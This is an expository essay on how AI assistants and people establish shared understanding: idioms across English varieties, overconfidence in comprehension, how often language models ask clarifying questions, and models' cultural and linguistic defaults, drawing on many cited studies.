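An assistant can often avoid both guessing and asking. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. It estimated the probability that the user wanted help, then did nothing if the probability was low, asked if it was in the middle, and went ahead if it was high. When it couldn't tell which day a message meant, it opened the calendar to the right week, which Horvitz calls "doing less" but doing it correctly.

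Giving a temperature in both Fahrenheit and Celsius, or briefly explaining an idiom, similarly lets one reply serve users with different backgrounds. Many such additions make a reply clumsy. A recipe that lists fifteen ingredients in both cups and grams is hard to read, and someone who knows every idiom may find the explanations patronizing.

The assistant can also state what it has assumed: "This is for a conventional oven. With a fan, set it to 180 °C." The user can correct the assumption but doesn't have to answer anything, and both now know what the reply assumes. Zheng and colleagues similarly suggest that an assistant show which of its conclusions depend on assumptions. Stating an assumption also helps the assistant check claims of membership. For example, "I have assumed that you would like me to call you mate" sounds absurd, so the assistant has good reason not to assume it.

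Following the user's own register takes even less effort. The assistant can reply in full, formal sentences to someone who writes that way, and it can safely use "piece of cake" with someone who has used the phrase. But this evidence is narrow, since a casual message doesn't show that the writer has ever watched American football. Matching someone's level of formality also doesn't require copying their dialect.

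When a question is still useful, it can come after a complete answer. A user who has the recipe can ignore "Would you like a version for a fan oven?" LookOut's questions were similarly easy to ignore, because the program displayed an apology and disappeared if the user was too busy to respond.

### The worked example with a cue and a question

We can use the earlier payoffs to judge when a guess is good enough. An unexplained football reference gains 1 if the user knows it and loses 4 if not. An explained one gains 0.6 if the user knows it and loses 0.5 if not, and plain wording scores 0.

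Suppose 30 percent of users know the phrase. A cue such as American spelling appears in the messages of 80 percent of those insiders and 20 percent of the outsiders. Among 1,000 users, 240 of the 300 insiders show the cue, and so do 140 of the 700 outsiders. Of the 380 users who show it, 240 know the phrase, so the cue raises *p* from 0.3 to 0.63.

If the assistant asks, it can use the bare reference with the 63 percent of users who know it and plain wording with the rest. Its average score is then 0.63, minus the penalty for asking.

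| Choice after seeing the cue | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Bare reference | −0.84 |
| Plain wording | 0 |
| Glossed reference | 0.19 |
| Ask first, if a question costs 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Ask first, if a question costs 0.2 | 0.43 |

An assistant that treats the likelier background as certain uses the bare reference and gets the worst result in the table. One that weighs both backgrounds uses the gloss. Asking is better than the gloss as long as the penalty for the question is below about 0.44. Zhang and colleagues' scale gives a rough idea of how easily a question could reach that limit, since it penalizes a clear but pointless question twice as much as a clear and useful one. If the penalty is 0.2 for the useful question, it is 0.4 for the pointless one, and asking is then worth 0.23, barely more than the gloss.

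An answer can also be useful more than once. Even with a penalty of 0.5 for asking, asking once and using the answer for two references scores 0.76, while glossing both scores 0.39. A recipe rarely needs two football references, but a user's preferred units may matter in every later reply.

The cue also helps the assistant decide whom to ask. Among the 620 users who don't show it, only 60 know the phrase, so *p* is about 0.10, which is too low to justify a question that subtracts 0.2. The assistant gains an average of 0.10 per user if it asks all 1,000, and 0.16 if it asks only the 380 who show the cue and writes plainly to the others.

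## Whether idioms and jokes fail across backgrounds, and whether speakers notice

Some wrong guesses by an assistant about a user's background will do little harm if idioms and jokes rarely fail between people of different backgrounds, or if people speak up when they don't understand a phrase. Linguists have looked for such failures in recorded conversations between people from different countries. Psychologists have asked speakers and listeners whether a message was understood, and then checked their answers.

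### Idioms in English as a shared second language

When a Brazilian engineer calls a Korean supplier, they will probably speak English, which neither grew up speaking. Linguists call this English as a lingua franca. Seidlhofer (2004), in *Research Perspectives on Teaching English as a Lingua Franca*, cites an estimate that about 80 percent of spoken exchanges in English as a second or foreign language include no native speaker.

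Research projects at the University of Vienna on English conversations between people with different first languages suggested that many mistakes teachers work hard to correct rarely cause misunderstanding. Speakers dropped the *-s* from verbs like "walks", left out articles or said "we have to study about", and the others still understood them. Unfamiliar words did cause trouble, especially when the speaker couldn't paraphrase. Idioms, phrasal verbs and other fixed expressions also caused trouble when one person used them and the other didn't know them, which Seidlhofer calls unilateral idiomaticity. Her examples include "this drink is on the house" and "can we give you a hand".

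Every word in those two examples appears in a beginner's course, so a writer who checks a reply for difficult vocabulary will find nothing wrong with either example. An instruction to use simple words would not remove "piece of cake" from the chicken recipe.

Seidlhofer offered these observations as hypotheses and wrote that nobody yet had reliable quantitative findings. She also reported that misunderstandings are infrequent in lingua franca conversation. One reason may be a habit that the linguist Alan Firth named "let it pass", in which people who understand enough to carry on ignore the parts they missed. Juliane House, another linguist, warned that apparent agreement may hide problems. A low count of visible misunderstandings could therefore mean that idioms rarely fail, or that they fail often and listeners politely move on.

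The subtitle of Prodromou's *Kettles of fish* (2007) is "does unilateral idiomaticity exist?" Prodromou looked for actual cases in a corpus (a searchable collection of real language) and in an email survey of fifty native and non-native users of English. The challenge was reasonable, because a few good examples don't show how common a problem is. But neither method can settle the question, because a transcript shows a missed idiom only if the listener reacts to it, and survey respondents can report only the failures they noticed. Respondents may also remember one embarrassing failure better than a hundred idioms that worked.

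Prodromou's thesis, *'You see, it's sort of tricky for the L2-user'*, starts from the puzzle that idioms help native speakers talk fluently, yet even successful second-language users can find them elusive. An idiom can be hard to learn and still cause little misunderstanding in conversation, because the context often supplies the meaning.

Context can also suggest the wrong meaning. *How native and non-native speakers of English interpret unfamiliar formulaic sequences* (Wray, Bell and Jones, 2016) discusses a sentence about a man named Walter who, at sixty, "kicked over the traces" and ran away to Brazil. The traces are straps on a horse's harness, and the idiom means to rebel against convention. Someone who knows only the more common meaning of "traces" may picture Walter kicking dust over his footprints so nobody can follow him. Both readings fit the sentence, so two people could use the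 phrase with each other for some time before discovering they mean different things by it.

Some idioms are more likely than others to fail unnoticed. "Piece of cake" is so out of place in an answer about chicken that a reader who doesn't know it will probably realize they have missed something. "Don't spike the ball" is riskier, because a cook holding a meat thermometer may take it as advice about where to insert the thermometer. Idioms that resemble a phrase in the reader's own language can also mislead. A German speaker may take "over the hill" as good news, because *über den Berg* means "past the worst".

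Experience with English is of limited help with idioms because most of them are rare. Wray and colleagues found "take a rain check" only 19 times in a 450-million-word corpus of American English. They also asked people to work out the meanings of ten obsolete expressions from Georgette Heyer's historical novels, shown in their original context. Native speakers relied significantly more on context and analogy, whereas non-native speakers were much more likely to mention individual words they didn't know. An unknown word gives a reader something to ask about, but an idiom made of familiar words, such as "over the hill", does not.

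Idioms from another background don't always fail. *Idioms in intercultural communication* examines German, Afrikaans and Zulu speakers who use English to manage a project, and explains an idiom's success or failure partly by the bodily experience behind it and partly by what the speakers are doing together. "Can I give you a hand?" is easy to understand from someone who is already reaching for your suitcase. An assistant can't make such gestures, so users have to understand its idioms without them.

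Lingua franca speakers also make their own idioms. In *Accommodation and the idiom principle in English as a Lingua Franca*, Seidlhofer (2009) describes how they build temporary phrases together during a conversation, whether or not a native speaker would use them. These phrases help the speakers agree on a meaning and create rapport by marking everyone present as a member of the group.

This is personal common ground, and it answers part of the case against familiarity. Both people took part in the conversation the phrase relies on, so neither needs to come from a particular country to understand it. An assistant can do something similar. If a cook calls an oversized chicken "the beast", the assistant can write that the beast needs another twenty minutes. That is friendly and a little playful, and it assumes only that the cook remembers their own joke. But the assistant has to wait for the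 user to supply something, so this kind of familiarity is rarely available in a first reply.

### Jokes and memes

A joke can fail in more ways than an idiom. The cook may not realize that the clucking chicken is a joke, may realize it but not see what is funny, or may understand it and dislike it. An explanation can help a reader who lacks the background, but not one who finds the joke presumptuous. If a stranger had teased Kotthoff's Viennese hostess about her cheap wine, explaining the price sticker would have made it worse.

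Recorded conversations probably understate the risk of joking across cultures. Bell found that people tend to avoid teasing across cultures, so many of the riskiest jokes never get told. The jokes that work between strangers are mostly ones the speaker judged safe enough to try, so their success is weak evidence about what happens when a speaker jokes with everyone as freely as with old friends. Listeners may also laugh out of politeness, so the speaker thinks the joke worked.

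Memes, the captioned images people share online, make it easier to test understanding because researchers can show the same one to many people. For *MemeBridge*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to contribute ten memes each, explain every meme, and describe how someone from another culture might misread it. The instructions included the example of an outsider taking "Netflix and chill", a euphemism for sex, as an invitation to watch television. After removing weak entries, the researchers had 621 memes.

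Sixty-three Chinese participants then chose among three explanations of each meme they saw: the correct one, the misreading the American contributor had imagined, and a misreading GPT-4 had written while playing a Chinese viewer who knew little about American culture.

| Explanation | Share of Chinese participants' choices |
|---|---|
| Correct | 58.8% |
| Misreading imagined by GPT-4 | 24.0% |
| Misreading imagined by the American contributor | 17.1% |

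Someone guessing at random would have been right a third of the time. The participants did clearly better but still missed about two memes in five. They may have had an advantage over most people in China, since the researchers recruited them through university mailing lists and social media groups for Chinese international communities.

It is less certain that culture explains the mistakes. No Americans took the same test, so some of the questions may simply have been hard. Participants also labeled each meme as positive, negative or neutral, and they matched the American label 45 percent of the time. But Americans disagreed about these labels too. On average, about 66 percent of the four raters chose the most common one. Zhu and colleagues point out that the Chinese participants matched the American label less often on memes that required cultural knowledge (44 percent) than on the others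 (53 percent). However, they explained the cultural memes slightly better than the others (60 percent against 54), though this difference was not statistically significant.

The Americans' predictions accounted for about 42 percent of the wrong answers people chose, and GPT-4's accounted for the other 58 percent. Zhu and colleagues conclude that Americans may struggle to predict how Chinese people will read their memes. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the Americans, who had to imagine an outsider from no particular country, while GPT-4 was told that the reader was Chinese. The wrong answers people choose in a multiple-choice test may also differ from the misreadings they would come up with on their own.

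Even so, the Americans had chosen the memes themselves and had been told to think about outsiders, yet their predictions were less tempting than a machine's. A developer who checks an assistant's replies for phrases a foreigner might miss is doing much the same task, and will probably overlook many of them.

### Friends, spouses and strangers

People do make some allowance for outsiders, but they seem to make less for people they feel close to, as Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2011) found in *The closeness-communication bias*. In one experiment, a student told another student how to move objects around a grid that had five slots the first student couldn't see into. If the instruction was to move "the mouse", the second student might see both a computer mouse that they could both see and a toy mouse in a hidden slot. The instruction had to mean the computer mouse, because the student giving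 it didn't know the toy was there.

Listeners moved the hidden object in 15 percent of trials with a stranger and 24 percent with a friend. Eye tracking showed that they were about equally likely to glance at it in both cases, but they took longer to correct themselves with a friend. Savitsky and colleagues argue that people start from their own point of view and then adjust for the other person's, and that they put less effort into adjusting when they expect a friend to see things as they do.

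Another experiment used 24 married couples, who had been together an average of 14 years. Each person read ambiguous phrases aloud and tried to convey one of four meanings by tone of voice. "What have you been up to?" could express friendly interest, annoyance at someone who was late, suspicion of an affair, or a playful guess about a surprise party. The speaker's spouse and another couple then guessed which meaning the speaker intended.

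Speakers expected their spouses to understand them better than the strangers did, but the spouses showed no statistically significant advantage. The experiment had only 12 sessions to analyze, so it could have missed a modest one. Among 60 college students who did the task in well-acquainted pairs, friends may have done slightly better than strangers, but speakers expected a much larger advantage than they got.

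Savitsky and colleagues don't claim that closeness makes communication worse overall. Friends may feel freer to ask what someone meant, and they can communicate quickly and accurately about subjects they share, as a chef and sous-chef can in their own kitchen. The danger is in assuming that what they share in one area extends to another.

*Familiarity breeds overconfidence* (2021) extends the question of whether closeness makes people overconfident from marriage to group membership and shared experience, which correspond roughly to communal and personal common ground. Group membership is more relevant to an assistant and its users than marriage is. If belonging to the same group makes people careless, then even a correct guess about a user's background carries a risk. A nurse who learns that a patient is also a nurse may skip an explanation the patient needs because they work in a different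 specialty.

### How much people overestimate understanding

The best evidence about noticing comes from an experiment in which half the listeners didn't know the language. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, Lau and colleagues (2022) recruited 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers, most of them in Beijing. Each pair sat back to back so that they could communicate only by voice. The speaker said 12 ambiguous phrases in Chinese, such as "What have you been up to?", and tried to convey one of four meanings for each.

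After each phrase, the listener picked a meaning and said whether they thought it was right. The speaker said whether they thought the listener had understood, and whether someone who knew no Chinese could pick out the meaning from a recording. Later, 120 Americans who knew no Chinese read the phrases and possible meanings in English, listened to the recordings, and judged from the voice which meaning the speaker had in mind. Both speakers and listeners had incentives to do well.

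| Listener | Actually right | Listener believed | Speaker expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 44% | 85% | 70% |
| American who knew no Chinese | 35% | 65% | 50% |

Random guessing would have been correct 25 percent of the time. The Americans did better than this without knowing any of the language, presumably because the intonation conveyed some of the meaning. Speakers lowered their estimates by 20 points for the Americans, but those estimates were still 15 points too high.

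Confidence barely predicted accuracy. For Chinese listeners, the average correlation between the two was 0.17, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For Chinese speakers it was 0.23 when they judged Chinese listeners and 0.09 when they judged Americans. In 61 percent of exchanges between Chinese pairs, both speaker and listener believed they had succeeded. They were wrong in 48 percent of those cases, or nearly three in ten of all exchanges.

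These figures suggest that the Chinese listeners suspected, and so could have caught by asking, roughly 18 percent of their misunderstandings. Out of 100 phrases, they misunderstood 56. They believed they were right about 85, but 54 percent of those beliefs were wrong, so they failed to notice about 46 of their mistakes and suspected the other 10.

The same calculation for the Americans gives 65 mistakes. They suspected about 25 of these, or 38 percent, and took the other 40 or so for successes. The outsiders made more mistakes overall but missed fewer of them. Knowing they were outsiders seems to have made them a little more careful, though still not careful enough.

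Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026), in *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, tested listeners between those two extremes, who half know the language. They gave Italian and Mandarin speakers a similar task with recordings in Spanish and in Northern Jiangsu Chinese, a dialect that Mandarin speakers find closer to their own language than Spanish is. Participants again read each sentence in their native language first. Native Spanish speakers later did the task in Spanish for comparison.

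| Listeners | Recording | Actually right | Believed they were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | Northern Jiangsu Chinese | 26% | 54% |
| Italian | Spanish | 40% | 80% |
| Mandarin | Spanish | 32% | 77% |
| Mandarin | Northern Jiangsu Chinese | 30% | 83% |
| Spanish | Spanish | 42% | 89% |

Italians understood Spanish speakers better than they understood Chinese speakers, but their confidence rose more than their accuracy. In the Mandarin results, the familiar dialect made listeners more confident but no more accurate. Ren and colleagues found that differences in confidence statistically accounted for the effect of closeness in both groups.

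If this pattern holds within a language, the users most likely to misread an American idiom without noticing may be fluent English speakers from other countries. For example, tabling a proposal means putting it aside in the United States but bringing it up for discussion in Britain. A British manager who reads that a committee "tabled" her plan knows every word and has no reason to ask, whereas a beginner might look the verb up. Ren and colleagues suggest testing written text and accents within a language, but their experiments covered neither.

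### What carries over to written chat

The experiments with recordings allowed no feedback, so Lau and colleagues apply their results directly to one-way messages such as emails, voicemails and text messages, and only tentatively to conversation, where people can ask questions and correct each other. Chat with an assistant falls between the two, because each reply arrives whole but the user can answer it immediately.

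The percentages shouldn't carry over to chat, because the researchers chose phrases that could mean four different things and made tone of voice the main clue. Most sentences in a recipe are much less ambiguous. Unlike someone who heard a recording once, a chat user can also reread the reply, look up the one-yard line, or ask the assistant what it meant.

Writing, however, lacks the intonation that helped the Americans beat chance. Lau and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who wrote sarcastic emails "heard" the sarcasm in their own words and overestimated how obvious it would be to the recipients, who also overestimated their own understanding. A deadpan joke in a chat reply can be misjudged in the same way. Participants in the Chinese experiment also knew that every phrase was ambiguous, but a cook reading a recipe gets no such warning.

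People also don't always use the chance to ask questions well. Lau and colleagues describe a study of hospital interns who handed over their patients at the end of a shift. The interns could talk freely, and the stakes were far higher than in a recipe. Yet for 60 percent of patients, the incoming intern did not identify what the departing intern considered the most important information, and both rated the handovers highly.

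Feedback can itself go wrong. A man named Y. Bassok once phoned a travel agent, who asked for his first initial and last name. He said "Y", which she heard as "why?", so she told him she needed it for the reservation. He explained that Y was his initial and spelled out his surname. She apparently took the last two letters for "OK", because the ticket that arrived was for a Y. Bass.

The findings about listeners apply more easily to chat than those about speakers, because the user is still a person. A common explanation for speakers' overconfidence is that they already know what they mean and can't easily imagine not knowing it. A language model may be overconfident for other reasons or in other cases, so researchers have to test it separately.

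An assistant can't rely on users to report a missed idiom. Asking "Does that make sense?" adds little if listeners think they understood most of what they got wrong. It's better to ask a question that the user can answer correctly only after understanding the instruction, such as "What does the thermometer in the thigh read now?" A cook who replies "200, like you said" has read the oven dial, and the assistant can correct the mistake before anyone eats the chicken.

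## What models presume, and whose habits they fall back on

Users seldom say when they haven't understood an idiom, so the assistant has to do most of the checking. Researchers have measured how often models check, and the results changed a lot between 2023 and 2026. A model that doesn't check has to rely on assumptions, and its assumptions about kitchens, manners or English usually come from a particular place.

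### Putting a model in a person's place

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, used written conversations between two people, one of whom was the expert: an English teacher, a person giving emotional support, or a person asking for a donation to charity. They took 100 conversations of each kind. At each of the expert's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 everything the two people had written so far, told it which role to play, and had it write the next message. They then returned to the real conversation for the next turn, so the model and the expert always responded to the same messages.

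They counted three kinds of grounding acts. A clarifying question checks what the other person meant. A follow-up question asks for more about something already understood. An acknowledgment is a message, such as "I see," that only signals understanding.

In one lesson, a student says they are the leader of their class, "like the president or mayor". The teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" A head girl is a senior pupil in a British school, so the teacher is checking whether a term from one school system fits another. GPT-3.5 wrote that this was great to hear and that leading a class is a big responsibility. It used no idiom that could confuse anyone, but it responded as if "leader of my class" were clear.

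| Share of messages (people / GPT-3.5) | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgments | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9% / 10.8% | 12.9% / 1.1% | 3.1% / 0% |
| English lessons | 12.0% / 11.6% | 16.6% / 5.7% | 3.8% / 0.6% |
| Charity appeals | 8.2% / 1.7% | 6.1% / 1.8% | 0.3% / 0% |

On average, the model's messages were 77.5 percent less likely than the experts' to contain a grounding act, but the gap varied a lot. In the English lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did. Under the strict definition of an acknowledgment, a message that begins "I understand" and continues with five pieces of advice doesn't count, so part of the gap reflects the model's tendency to write long messages.

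Shaikh and colleagues also checked whether the model grounded at the same points as the person. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.11 for follow-up questions and acknowledgments and almost exactly 0 for clarifying questions. Human experts don't all choose the same moments either, so a fairer target than 1 is about 0.38, the average agreement when other people did the same task with the emotional support conversations.

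### What training changed

GPT-3.5 Instruct, an older style of OpenAI model, asked follow-up questions in 29 percent of its emotional support messages, close to the human rate. The chat version of GPT-3.5 did so in only 11 percent, and GPT-4 in 12 percent. OpenAI doesn't publish enough about its training to explain the difference, so Shaikh and colleagues trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, and tested it repeatedly during training.

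The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate example conversations and had no measurable effect on how well the model's timing agreed with people's. The second stage, preference optimization, trains a model towards the replies that raters or a learned scorer prefer. Agreement worsened for all three acts as this stage went on, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89.

A likely reason is that raters tend to prefer replies without questions. In the preference data, 13.8 percent of the replies marked as better contained a question, against 18.4 percent of those marked as worse. Raters have good reason to favor a reply that answers the request, because if it rests on a wrong assumption, the problem appears in the user's next message, which they never see.

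Preference optimization harmed the timing of grounding acts, such as follow-up questions and acknowledgments, more than their frequency. After it, the Mistral model asked fewer follow-up questions (16 percent of messages, down from 20) but acknowledged more often (19 percent, up from 12). In a separate family of preference-trained Llama models, the rate of grounding acts fell by an average of 7 or 12 percent, depending on the method, while agreement with people on when to use them fell by about 40 percent.

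Shaikh and colleagues then told GPT-3.5 to ask and acknowledge when appropriate, which made it ask more without teaching it when a question was needed. In emotional support, follow-up questions rose from 10.8 to 42.3 percent of messages, well above the human rate of 27.9 percent. Acknowledgments and clarifying questions also became more common but stayed well below the human rates. The timing of follow-up questions moved closer to people's, with agreement rising from 0.12 to 0.26, but the few clarifying questions matched people's choices slightly worse than chance.

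### Newer models

Models from 2025 ask for missing information more readily, at least when the gap is obvious. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 500 questions that each lacked a crucial piece of information. A model lost points if it didn't ask for that information or asked about something less important. The average score was 24 percent, and 12 of the older models scored below 10 percent. GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 62 and 81 percent. One earlier model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 67 percent, but its score dropped when the researchers added almost anything to the question, even a word limit, so a user who wants a short answer can't rely on it to ask.

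Zheng and colleagues also cite OpenAI's and Anthropic's product documentation as signs that assistants increasingly ask before they answer. But a model may ask too late or not at all. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* gave three models office tasks with missing details on a simulated company's computer system, along with a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 used the tool in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash never. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43 percent of the way through the work, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50 percent of the way through. By then, a model may have done much of the work based on a guess.

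When the gap is subtler, models again ask few questions. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person sees the finished pattern and a model sees 24 similar-looking pieces. The person describes a piece and the model places it. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification after 3.5 percent of instructions and GPT-5 after 16.7 percent, with GPT-5.5 in between.

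The models could estimate their own uncertainty to some extent. When the researchers asked them separately how likely each piece was to be the right one, vaguer instructions produced more uncertain estimates. Yet in the puzzle, the models went ahead with a move on most of the turns where they were least certain. They often confirmed the move by repeating the person's own description. If a person asks for "the pink piece" and is told that the pink piece is in place, the model seems to have understood, but its reply would be the same whichever pink piece it had moved.

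People had no good way to catch these errors. Poelitz and colleagues split 210 participants into five groups and showed them recorded moves. The group that saw only the model's original messages accepted 78 percent of the wrong moves. Another group, which also read a precise description of each piece and an expression of doubt whenever a move was wrong, accepted 36 percent. The researchers could place those doubts correctly because they knew the answers. Doubts based on the model's own estimates could do more harm than good, so making an assistant sound unsure more often isn't enough.

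Another matching task shows that a model can presume common ground it never built with its partner. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a director describes 12 baskets with no obvious names so that a partner can put them in order, and the pair repeats this for four rounds. Pairs of people developed the usual shorthand for the baskets, and their accuracy rose by about four percentage points per round while their conversations got shorter.

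With GPT-5.2 as director and a person as partner, the descriptions shrank about as fast as they did between people, but accuracy fell by about 15 points per round. The model also reused less of its earlier wording. Human directors could say less because their partner had already agreed to a name for each basket, whereas GPT-5.2 said less without that agreement. There were only 17 such pairs, and the researchers had told the model to be concise and switched off its extended reasoning to keep it quick, so a different setup might do better. Zeng and colleagues also describe a later analysis of real chat logs by Shaikh and others, which found that early failures to establish shared understanding predicted trouble further into the conversation.

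*When Less Is More* (Qi, 2026) comes closest to repeating the 2023 method, using counseling conversations. Qi selected moments when a human counselor had only acknowledged what a client said, and asked models to write the next message. GPT-5.4 never produced a brief acknowledgment in 284 Chinese and 300 Japanese cases. Its Chinese replies averaged 132 characters, while the counselors' averaged five. When Qi told it to respond minimally while the client was still talking, it did so in 97 percent of the Chinese cases and 82 percent of the Japanese ones.

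That shows the model can be brief, but it doesn't test whether the model can tell when brevity is appropriate, because every test case called for it. A model that followed the instruction blindly would have scored 100 percent. Qi also had two other models grade the replies for qualities such as comprehensiveness and professionalism. GPT-5.4's long Chinese replies scored 2.23 out of a possible 2.25, while the human counselors' replies scored 0.46. Training a model towards such grades would penalize acknowledgment, much as the 2023 preference data penalized questions.

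Given these results, the general claim that models don't ground is out of date. Several newer models ask about a missing fact when any careful reader would notice the gap. They still do badly when they have to recognize that a description, a silence or an apparently clear request might not mean what it seems to. An assistant needs this harder skill to notice that 400 has no unit.

### Distant in tone, presumptuous in content

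The best direct comparison with human politeness suggests that assistants are less familiar in tone than people are, although tone is usually what people mean when they complain that assistants are too familiar. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) gave people and three models short scenes in which someone asks for an opinion on their work, such as a presentation. Each scene stated the speaker's true opinion on a scale from zero to three hearts. Some scenes also stated whether the speaker wanted to be informative, kind or both, while others gave no aim.

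As the rating rose, people used more positive politeness, such as praise and interest, and less negative politeness, such as hedging. The models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) also praised more, but they kept hedging even when the speaker loved the work. People wrote "awesome" and "great", while the models tended to write "fabulous" and "excellent". Zhao and Hawkins warn that a listener may take hedged praise to mean the speaker didn't really like the work.

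Yet when 156 other people compared the replies, they preferred the models' in 66 percent of trials. The preference was weakest, at about 58 percent, for scenes with no stated aim, which are the closest to ordinary conversation. The mix of politeness strategies didn't differ significantly between the chosen and rejected replies, so the result doesn't show that people like hedging. The evaluators were also judging replies to somebody else, and a person who had just finished a presentation might care more whether the praise sounded wholehearted.

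*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) found a similar pattern in longer answers. Three models hedged more than human therapists and used "I" less. The models' answers were also longer and harder to read, though slightly more positive.

Models seem more likely to be too obvious than to make references that only some people understand. Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, had models play a card game in which a player gives a clue to a picture and scores only if some of the other players guess it, but not all. A good clue therefore relies on something that only some of the other players know. Depending on the model, between 52 and 76 percent of clues were so obvious that every other player guessed the card.

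Ahuja and colleagues then gave two of the players the same set of stories. GPT-5 referred to the stories in 93 percent of its clues when it was told that another player had them, and in only 20 percent when it wasn't, which is sensible with a stranger. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell only from 96 percent to 83, although its written reasoning showed awareness of the shared stories in just 5 percent of cases. It alluded to the stories mainly because they were available. The clues worked quite well because another player happened to have read the same stories, but Gemini had no basis, in Lewis's sense, for expecting that. An assistant that writes about the one-yard line because American football fills its training data makes the same mistake, and its user may not know the game.

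Tone and presumption can therefore vary independently:

| | Assumes a Fahrenheit oven | Works with either oven |
|---|---|---|
| Distant tone | "It may be advisable to set the oven to 400." | "It may be advisable to set the oven to 200 °C (400 °F)." |
| Familiar tone | "Lucky guests! Set the oven to 400." | "Lucky guests! Set the oven to 200 °C (400 °F)." |

The hedge in the first row addresses whether the cook should follow the advice, but doesn't make the cook any more able to follow it. If a developer hears that an assistant presumes too much and makes it more formal, the assistant will move up a row in this table when it needed to move right. The evidence on politeness suggests that many models already start in the top row, and the evidence on grounding suggests that they often stay in the left-hand column.

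### Whether the default is American

Fahrenheit is the American convention, and many people suspect that models' other defaults are American too. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested this with a questionnaire designed for comparing countries. It has 24 questions on topics such as job security, free time, national pride, and whether an employee may break a company rule for the company's good. The answers give scores on six cultural dimensions defined by the psychologist Geert Hofstede, including individualism and acceptance of unequal power.

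Each of eight models took the survey 50 times, as though it were 50 respondents. Luther and Brown added up the differences between each model's scores and a country's on six dimensions. A model that differed by ten points on every dimension would have a distance of 60. They repeated the survey with a cultural prompt, a standing instruction that names the culture the model should reflect. They did this for China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States.

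| Model | Nearest of the six countries, with no cultural prompt | Reported change in total distance with prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | United States (52) | 31% closer |
| GPT-5 | United States (87) | 17% closer |
| DeepSeek-V3 | United States (97) | 16% closer |
| GPT-4.1 | United States (108) | 4% closer |
| Claude Opus 4 | United States (114) | 13% closer |
| Llama 3.1 | Iran (68) | 27% further away |
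| GPT-4 | Iran (89) | 6% closer |
| Mistral Large | None close | Largest improvement |

The figure for DeepSeek-V3.1 overstates its improvement. Its total distance from the six countries fell from 1,037 to 792, a drop of 24 percent, but Luther and Brown seem to have divided by the later total. If they did the same for the other models, those figures are slightly off too. Mistral Large improved most, but it also started furthest away, with a total of 1,234.

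Five of the eight models scored closest to the United States. These included both models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, which scored further from China than from any other country. GPT-5 gave much the same answers with no instruction about culture as it did when told to be American, and the instruction only reduced its distance from the American scores from 87 points to 83.

When prompted for France, all eight models ended up nearer to the United States than to France, by an average of 72 points. GPT-5, for example, was 159 points from France and 75 from the United States. The prompts increased the models' total distance from France by 14 percent. An assistant that learns its user is French and adjusts may therefore give less French answers, at least on this measure. Prompts for India worked better, cutting the total distance from India by 22 percent.

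The survey can't establish that the default is American rather than, say, Canadian or Australian, because neither Canada nor Australia was among its six countries. Ten of the 24 questions drew nearly the same average answer from every model under every prompt, so one or two questions account for much of the difference on each dimension. GPT-5's closeness to the United States on questions about bosses and free time doesn't prove that it will write about football, just as Llama 3.1's scores don't show that it is likely to quote Persian proverbs. Researchers have to count the idioms in a model's writing to learn whose it uses.

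The results suggest that a model can have a cultural leaning even when it is given no cultural instruction. The French results also suggest that naming a country may not be enough to remove that leaning.

### Neutral English has owners too

A developer who asks for neutral English, with no football references, no "mate" and no regional idioms, may not avoid the problem, because what sounds neutral to one group is the way that group writes. Linguists use the term "standard language ideology" for the belief that one variety of a language is correct and the others are departures from it.

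*AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) describes a dispute over the word "delve", which ChatGPT once used so often that readers treated it as a sign of machine writing. Some press articles blamed the Nigerian workers who had helped to train the system, and one warned that users might need to "remove peculiar words". The paper objects that the articles assumed this explanation was true and presented Nigerian English as a contaminant. People online replied that "delve" had long been ordinary in formal writing in Nigeria and elsewhere, often among people who had learned English from books, so a reader in Lagos can see nothing odd in a word that a reader in London finds suspicious.

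Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, measured what happens when models tidy up English from India, Singapore and Nigeria. Their leading example is an Indian office phrase, "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest", which becomes a request to complete the task and respond promptly. The new version keeps the meaning but drops "kindly", which shows respect for rank, and two phrases that an Indian colleague would find normal.

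They collected emails, news articles and social media posts and searched them for 108 such markers. Five small open models then rewrote each text. Asked to make the texts more professional and grammatically correct, the models removed these shares of the markers:

| Kind of marker | Example | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness and social position | "Respected sir" | 71.5% |
| Grammar | "discuss about" | 56.3% |
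| Vocabulary | "do the needful" | 37.1% |
| All markers | | 53.1% |

Navneet and colleagues also report a much lower average of 10.3 percent per text across three prompts. That average seems to include many texts that had no marker to lose, since the collection held 624 markers in 1,490 texts, over a third of them American. The 53.1 percent figure is a better guide to what happens to a marker when a text has one.

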